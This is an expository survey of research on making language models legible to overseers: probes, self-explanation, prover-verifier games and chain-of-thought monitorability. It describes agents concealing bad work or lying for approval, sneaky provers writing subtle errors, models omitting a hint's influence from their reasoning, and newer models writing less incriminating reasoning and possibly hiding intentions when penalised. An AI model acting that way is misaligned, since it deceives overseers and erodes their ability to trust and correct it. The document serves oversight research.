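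*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes the largest of these models, Steerling-8B. Its developer, Guide Labs, used software to extract more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and to label over a trillion tokens with them. The concept layer accounts for 4 per cent of the model's 8 billion parameters. The model's average benchmark score is within about 10 per cent of the scores of similar-sized open models that took 2 to 16 times as much computation to train. In smaller models, the loss in performance from adding the concepts stayed roughly constant as the researchers increased the computation.

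These results suggest that a long list of concepts need not make a language model much worse. But the concept layer comes just before the output, so it explains the last step of the computation better than the earlier steps.

### Writing the state down and continuing from the text

Free text avoids the need for a fixed list of concepts. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) have one model describe an image in words and train a classifier on the description alone. The classifier can't use any visual detail that the description omits.

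A more ambitious proposal for the SmartVault would make the program write down its state and depend on what it wrote. Training would interrupt the program at random moments and take it through the following steps.

1. The program writes its current state as text.
2. A separate language model replaces the text with a paraphrase that a person would judge to have the same meaning.
3. The program discards all its other internal values and rebuilds a state from the paraphrase.
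4. It continues from the rebuilt state, and training rewards it for how well it then performs.

With a 10 per cent chance of interruption at each step, the program would get through 20 steps uninterrupted only about 12 per cent of the time, so it would need to write useful notes. Written reasoning is different because a model normally keeps its internal states while it writes.

The paraphrases destroy codes that depend on exact wording. To do well, the program has to express its state through differences in meaning that survive paraphrasing, and then recover the state from them. Some training cases would also leave out a sensor reading and give the missing information in ordinary words. This rewards the program for understanding the words as people do, and therefore for learning a map between its own concepts and human ones. Once in use, the program could keep producing notes for inspectors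 without having to use them itself.

In the case of the thief whose screen later rips, a note that the diamond is on its pedestal would lead the program to predict the wrong footage, while a note about the theft would let it predict the rip. The program therefore gets more reward for noting the truth than for noting what a viewer would believe. But if the theft never affects anything the program has to predict, leaving it out doesn't reduce the reward.

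A private code could also remain after paraphrasing, as "market" could in the description of Mia's story. Examples with known meanings can rule out such a code for familiar uses of a word, but "the diamond disappeared" might still mean something else when the cause is something no one has thought of.

A related proposal would translate a program's state into text and back throughout training. One loss would penalise differences between the original and rebuilt states, and another would penalise text unlike human writing. Dingeto tried a loss of the first kind, which pulled a model's activations towards their reconstructions. At every strength tested, it removed content that probes had been able to read, while the model still predicted text as well as before. A state is easier to rebuild if it contains less. Making the program work from the rebuilt state should protect content it needs for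 its task, but not content that only an inspector wants. Neither proposal includes its own experiment.

### RECAP

Dingeto's audit of translators for finished models led to a method that trains the model instead, called RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors). The designer chooses some content in advance and attaches linear predictors, called heads, to one of the model's layers. The heads try to read that content from the activation *h*, and the model and the heads together minimise

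L(language) + *w* × L(heads).

The first term is the usual loss for predicting text. The second measures how far the heads' readings are from the correct answers, and *w* sets the weight of this term. The correct answers come from outside the model, so the model can't reduce the second term by simplifying its states, which it did when the target was its own reconstruction.

Dingeto measures the added loss in nats. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p* nats. A probability of 0.200 gives a loss of 1.609 nats. Adding 0.001 nats to that loss corresponds to a probability of 0.1998, and adding 0.010 nats corresponds to 0.198.

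The first tests used small models trained on template stories such as the one about Mia. The designated content was the name, the place and the object. In all five runs, newly fitted probes read it with 100 per cent accuracy, and the training raised the models' loss by 0.001 nats. The heads could not read parts of a story that the model had not yet received, so they weren't producing content that wasn't there. Natural language autoencoders trained on these models described the designated content correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The new description of Mia's story correctly put her in the forest with a compass.

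Dingeto then continued training Pythia-160M with heads that had to detect which of 64 common words had occurred in the last 64 tokens. New probes detected these words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for a model trained without heads. Training with the heads raised the model's loss by about 0.010 nats, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the increase was between 0.14 and 0.20 nats, which lowers the probability of the correct token by 13 to 18 per cent.

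The first attempt with 512 words failed, but the heads' loss didn't reveal the failure. Most of the words were absent from any given passage, so the heads achieved a low loss by always predicting "absent". Dingeto found the problem by fitting separate probes and fixed it by giving more weight to the words that were present.

An autoencoder trained on the 64-word model was still unreliable. Only 44 per cent of the words it produced had occurred, though this was up from 6 per cent without RECAP. The probes were more useful as a check on its output. They ranked true words above false ones with an AUC of 0.96, against 0.82 without RECAP, and detected 93 per cent of the false words. When Dingeto replaced true words with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high, the probes still had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 without RECAP.

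These are good results for a change to training that takes few extra resources, but the task was easy in an important respect, because anyone can see which words are in a passage by reading it. The experiment also doesn't show that the model used the designated content, since swapping the activations that held it barely affected the model's behaviour.

### How long a fixed probe lasts

A fixed translation rule that works on one version of a program may not work on the next. Dingeto found that the accuracy of ordinary probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. The model still contained the information but stored it differently.

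Dingeto repaired the probes with an affine map, which multiplies each activation by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed list of numbers:

*h*(old) ≈ *A* × *h*(new) + *b*.

To find *A* and *b*, researchers run both versions of the model on the same texts and compare their activations. About 7,000 such pairs were enough to restore the probes without relabeling the texts in all nine cases tested, including some where probes were moved between separately trained models. Rotating the activations recovered only about half the lost accuracy, so the activations had changed by more than a rotation.

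An inspector who keeps the old model can therefore update a probe without choosing a convenient new meaning for it. But a map fitted to ordinary texts may be less accurate on unusual ones, and the inspector has to refit it as training continues.

Such a map cannot help if the information becomes unreadable. When Dingeto removed RECAP's heads and trained Pythia further, most of the gain in readability disappeared within 250 steps, even when measured with newly fitted probes. Applying the heads' loss at every tenth step preserved much of the gain. RECAP therefore has to be part of all later training if the designated content is to stay readable.

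### Training a model to explain itself

Another approach is to train a model to answer questions about its own workings. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used three kinds of question and got the correct answers by experimenting on a target model.

- What sort of text activates a given direction in the model? If it responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the answer might be "city names".
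- How would the output change if part of an activation came from another prompt? With an activation from a sentence about Rome, "Paris is the capital of" might continue with "Italy".
- Would the model still choose the same option in a multiple-choice question without the hint "Hint: B"?

The researchers kept the target fixed and trained a copy of it to answer the questions. They also trained other models on the same questions to test whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself.

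When the target was Qwen3-8B, its copy gave a completely correct answer to 64.0 per cent of the questions about swapped activations, while a Llama model did so for 54.1 per cent. On the questions about hints, the copy scored 83.4 per cent and the Llama model 58.1 per cent. Without this training, Qwen scored 5.0 per cent on swapped activations and 8.9 per cent on hints, so almost all of its ability to explain itself came from the training.

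The advantage seems to depend more on similarity to the target model than on being the same model. When the target was Llama-3.1-8B, a copy of it scored 76.2 out of 100 for describing directions. The earlier Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, a chat version of the target scored 77.1, and Qwen scored 70.3. A much larger Llama model scored 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 when the researchers first fitted a map between its activations and the target's.

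A copy may also have an easier way to answer the questions about hints. It can work out what it would choose without the hint and give that as the target's answer. This would be a useful prediction, but the copy would have made it without reading the target's internal state.

### Content that nobody designated

Every method with experimental support makes readable only the kinds of content that someone chose in advance. RECAP is the clearest example. Its probes were no better than those on the ordinary model at detecting random false claims for the next 64 most common words, which Dingeto had not designated (AUCs of 0.66 and 0.70). Li and colleagues' explainers could describe directions they had not seen in training, but they learned to answer only three kinds of question. The proposal for written notes has no fixed list but still needs examples to tie the program's words to their usual meanings.

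A test such as concept frustration might suggest that a list of concepts is incomplete. The designer would then have to identify the missing concept, label examples of it and train the program again.

The cases where an inspector most needs help are also the hardest for people to label. A designer could designate "the diamond is in the vault" as a concept, but would have to train the heads on cases that people can judge. In those cases, a human simulator, which answers as a person would, fits the labels as well as a head that reports the truth. Training might therefore make it easy to read what a person would believe about the diamond, but no easier to read whether the diamond is in the vault.

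## Having the agent write output that humans can follow

People who train an agent by rewarding its actions often have to judge an action without knowing what the agent knew when choosing it. Christiano called this the informed oversight problem. In an example from Arbital, the agent solves a sudoku that has many solutions but hands over only part of its answer. Even an overseer who is better at sudoku can't easily tell whether that part belongs to a full solution, because most of the solutions the overseer finds will differ from the agent's.

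Reading the agent's thoughts would help, but the overseer would first have to understand how the agent works inside. The overseer can avoid this by asking the agent to supply an explanation with its action. In the sudoku case, the agent can show the whole solution, which is easy to check.

The problem is harder when an honest explanation would count against the action. Suppose the agent has to produce pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. If a picture contains one, the agent could prove it by showing how to decode the message, but there is no short proof that a picture is clean. The overseer therefore needs a way to make the agent report its own bad work.

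### Rewarding explanations

Christiano raised the possibility of rewarding the agent for a sum:

reward = overseer's evaluation of the action + informativeness of the explanation.

In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders objects that the two terms can conflict. If an honest explanation would lower the evaluation, the agent will tend to withhold it, or choose a different action that is easy to explain but not necessarily good. For example, an agent asked to produce an original painting might copy an obscure work and not disclose it, if the overseer can't recognise the copy.

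| Painting and explanation | Evaluation | Informativeness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy, source kept secret | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| A copy, source admitted | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| A good original, briefly explained | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| A dull original full of references to explain | 4 | 5 | 9 |

The agent gets more reward for hiding the source of a copy than for admitting it. It gets the most reward for the dull painting, but only because there is so much to explain about it. A comment on Arbital's page warns about actions chosen because they leave a lot to explain.

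Saunders proposes that the overseer evaluate each action before reading its explanation, but with knowledge of all earlier explanations, and reward the explanation only for new information. Admitting to the copy then earns 8 + 3 = 11 the first time. After that, the overseer can spot such copies, so the next one earns only 1. The dull painting drops to 4 once its references are familiar, which leaves the good original, at 6, as the best choice. The agent gains nothing by saving its trick for later, because each action is a separate episode and training rewards only the current one.

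This removes the conflict, but it gives the highest reward for a bad action that the overseer hasn't seen before, so the agent has a reason to look for more of them. That may be tolerable for paintings, but a diamond can be stolen from a vault only once. Saunders also expects explanations to become harder to learn, since each kind earns a high reward only once. The agent might learn to deceive the overseer before it learns to explain the deception. The method also fails if an explanation doesn't help the overseer recognise similar cases.

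More recent work separates the rewards in another way. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write a confession after the main answer and rewarded its honesty separately from the answer's quality. A model can then admit to a shortcut without lowering its score for the task, and the confessions rarely missed misbehaviour. *Split Personality Training* instead trains a small add-on to report honestly. The add-on is inactive while the model writes its main answer, so training it can't change how the model does the task. Both designs need a training signal that distinguishes honest reports from false ones, so they still face the problem of labelling cases that people can't judge.

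### Who matches the concepts

Explanations still need concepts that the agent and its reader share. If people have no concept of the tiny machines in a plan, the agent can't simply name them. But it can match its concepts to the reader's by giving an example, defining a new term or answering a follow-up question, whereas researchers who build a translator have to find the correspondence map themselves. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess had no such help and had to work out its ideas from its moves.

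To explain well, the agent needs a good model of its reader. "The pawn move weakened the king" may be enough for a grandmaster, but a beginner needs to see the attack the move allows. The agent has to predict what someone will believe after reading its explanation, and it could use the same prediction to mislead them. A human simulator makes a very similar prediction about people who watch the vault's footage.

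The agent therefore also needs a reason to inform its reader rather than persuade them. A bonus for informativeness doesn't give it that reason if the overseer measures informativeness by how much an explanation changed their mind, because a surprising lie can change it as much as a surprising truth. An agent whose reward depends on approval might say that the diamond is safe because a guard has just checked the case, when there was no guard. Training can penalise this lie only if someone discovers it.

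### Training solutions that a weaker reader can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to train the reader to resist persuasion. A language model, the prover, wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scored how convincing they were. The prover earned reward for convincing the verifier of correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect solutions in its sneaky role. In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier provers, including sneaky solutions, and then trained the prover against it.

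The reward put convincing the verifier ahead of being right. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions to a problem and the verifier scores them 3, 1, 0 and 0, for an average of 1. The top solution earns 3 − 1 = 2 if its answer is correct and −2 if it isn't. The other three earn −1 each, even if they are correct.

For comparison, the researchers trained a prover on correctness alone. Its answers were still right, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Human checkers, who had 45 seconds for each solution, became slower and less accurate. After training with the verifier, people could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's. The helpful prover was substantially more accurate than the original model, but much less accurate than the prover trained on correctness alone. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility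 tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports an accuracy of 60 per cent for the helpful prover and 80 per cent for the one trained on correctness alone.

Encouragingly, solutions written for a small model also became easier for people to check. But in a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed, people got worse at catching the sneaky prover's mistakes as training went on, so the same training also produced more subtle errors. The verifier's size also mattered. One with about a thousandth of the prover's computation worked, one with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that people found hard to follow.

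Kim and Lee avoid most of the loss of accuracy by training a solver only for correctness, then training a second model to rewrite its solutions in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answers. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the rewritten solutions 56.9 per cent, compared with 22.3 per cent for their version of the 2024 method. They note that the 2024 method might have done better if its prover had been allowed to reason before writing its proof. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

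Kim and Lee call a rewritten solution faithful if it has the same final answer as the solver's. This is a much weaker requirement than accurately describing the solver's internal state, because the rewriting model could replace the solver's method with a completely different one. Kirchner and colleagues similarly say that a reader can verify a legible solution while ignoring how the prover reasoned about it. That is enough for a sum, because the reader can check every step on the page. But an explanation of why the diamond is safe depends on facts outside the text, so a reader can follow every step without learning that the camera is rigged.

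### Why written reasoning is partly legible

People now read explanations of this kind mostly in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its final answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that systems that "think" in human language give people a chance to notice an intent to misbehave, but warns that this chance may be fragile.

Much of this text is readable even if nobody trains the model to make it so, because the model learned to write from human texts. The model may also need the text to solve long problems, because a network can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next token, so it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. By contrast, when Claude described carrying the 1 after adding two numbers, it had already finished the sum, so the description didn't have to match how it had added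 them.

The text a model writes needn't contain all the information it uses, since it can still draw on its internal states while writing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* cites work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut written reasoning short or inserted mistakes and found that the final answer often stayed the same. In those cases, the answer didn't depend on the steps they had changed. If the answer does change, the result is harder to interpret. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that edited reasoning may be so unlike the model's own writing that the model behaves unpredictably, whether or not it had relied on the edited step.

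*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning text of two large models with their activations. On easy questions that mainly required recall, probes could read the final answer from the activations far earlier than an AI monitor could tell it from the text. The models were often already confident but kept writing. Stopping them at that point saved up to 80 per cent of the tokens with similar accuracy. On difficult science questions, it saved only up to 30 per cent, so more of the reasoning seems to have been necessary. The models also changed course in the text almost exclusively in responses where the probes' readings shifted a lot, which suggests that these changes were not just for show.

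### How often models admit to using a hint

Researchers usually test written reasoning by adding a hint to a question and, when the hint changes the model's answer, checking whether the model mentions it in its reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available parameters. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs that included one, or about 29 per cent. In those runs, the rate at which each model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. A model's training and family predicted this rate better than its size did.

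The wide range makes it hard to give a single figure for how honest written reasoning is. The rate also depends on how cases are classified. Young reports that three methods gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. The type of hint matters too. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent.

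People who see only the final answer learn much less. In a keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a follow-up, calls this gap approximate. A keyword can appear in a passage that rejects the hint, so the search probably counts some texts in which the model doesn't admit to using it.

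For the same reason, whether a model mentions a hint is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) observes that a model may mention a hint only when comparing it with its finished answer, and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Conversely, a model that always admits to using hints might still invent the rest of its reasoning.

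Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, used a stricter test that is closer to how people use AI agents. They asked 15 models about matters such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, and included information about the user's views, either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as one that retrieves emails. This information was either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw material from which the model had to infer it. Among the answers that took the user's side, the researchers counted how often the model had written that it was tailoring its answer to the user. Merely mentioning the user's views didn't count.

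All 15 models stated this decision less often when the information came from a tool than when the same wording came in a message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between tools and messages by at most 7 points.

These results are worrying for anyone who monitors agents, since agents get much of their information from tools. But the test may overstate the problem. Only 43 to 58 per cent of the answers matched the user's side, so some may have matched by coincidence, with no decision to report. If information from tools influences models less, more of the matches in those cases would be coincidental, and that alone would produce part of the gap.

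### Whether written reasoning is becoming less informative

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) list the conditions that make a model's written reasoning useful to a monitor. The model must rely on it for complex tasks, people must be able to read it, and it must reflect the computation behind the answer. The monitor must also be able to detect harmful behaviour in it, and do so better than from the model's actions alone. They conclude that written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring the most advanced models, and cite concerns that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published about their own models.

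OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model has more control than its predecessor over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to write anything incriminating. Much of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found no sign that it hid messages in ordinary-looking text. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue. They found that better base models and some design changes let models do more without writing anything down, and that some kinds of training can give models more control over what they write. They call their measures imperfect proxies. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) also reports that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening,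 based on the British government's tests of new models.

Davies and Bearman point out that if developers penalise a model for writing about bad intentions, it might hide the intentions instead of changing its behaviour. Written reasoning is more useful as evidence if training doesn't reward the model for how the reasoning looks.

### One hint, read in two ways

Suppose a model would normally answer B to a multiple-choice question. Someone adds a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. The model now answers C, and its reasoning supports C without mentioning the professor. An inspector sees only this second run.

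An inspector who knows the subject can find mistakes in the reasoning without access to the activations. But the reasoning doesn't mention the professor, and the model may have generated it to fit an answer it had already reached.

A probe could show that the activations favoured C before the model wrote anything. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) uses probes both before and after the written reasoning to detect this kind of motivated reasoning. But a probe trained to read the coming answer would reveal nothing about the professor or about whether the argument for C was any good.

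A natural language autoencoder's description might mention the professor without anyone asking. Such descriptions have revealed that a model suspected it was being tested when its output didn't mention this. But the description might also include an invented motive. The model has read the professor's opinion, so the opinion will probably leave some trace in the activations even if it doesn't affect the answer. A verbalizer that detects the trace could add "the model defers to authority" because that is a plausible explanation for such a prompt.

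The two accounts can therefore disagree in ways that call for different explanations.

| Written reasoning | Translator's output | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention the professor | "The model follows the professor" | The model left out its real reason, or the translator mistook a trace of the prompt for a reason |
| Says it follows the professor | No sign of the professor | The translator missed the influence, or the model would have chosen C anyway |

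To tell which explanation is right, the inspector can delete the professor's sentence and rerun the model several times. If the answer goes back to B every time, the sentence mattered, and the original reasoning left out something important. If the answer stays C, the translator was probably wrong about the motive. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) applies a similar test to models that make forecasts. It removes real evidence from the prompt or inserts misleading evidence, then measures how much the stated forecast and a probe's reading of the activations each change. If the stated forecast changes a lot, the written reasoning should visibly change too.

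Agreement between the accounts is useful only if they are independent, which depends on when the inspector reads the activations. According to *Why2Speak* (2026), activations from the end of the reasoning may contain information copied from the text the model has just written. A probe that finds the stated reason there may only be recovering it from that text. In the paper's experiment on a model that could act or abstain, probes predicted the decision little better than a text-only baseline for the first three-quarters of the reasoning. The probes scored between 0.64 and 0.68 during that period, where 0.5 is guessing, and rose to 0.976 at the end. An inspector who wants a second opinion on the professor should therefore read the activations before the reasoning starts, although the decision may not have formed by then.

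Wang, He and colleagues (2026) automate the comparison in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. They use a method related to the Jacobian lens to put a model's computation into words at each token of its reasoning. They then track how concepts emerge, pass through the layers and appear in the output, and train a classifier to recognise unfaithful reasoning from these patterns. Across four datasets, they report a 28.4 per cent gain in balanced accuracy over an AI judge and an average improvement of 16.0 per cent over probes.

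When a model's reasoning disagrees with the translator's output, it seems safer to run further tests than to train the model until the two agree. Training might teach the model to mention the professor, but it could also teach the model to keep the professor's influence out of the activations that the translator reads. The inspector would then lose the warning that the disagreement had provided.

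Those tests are easier to run in the professor example than in the diamond example. An inspector can delete a sentence from a prompt and see how the answer changes. But if a plan for the vault depends on a kind of tampering nobody has thought of, the inspector doesn't know what to delete. The inspector would then read in both a human simulator's answer and a persuasive written explanation that the diamond is safe.
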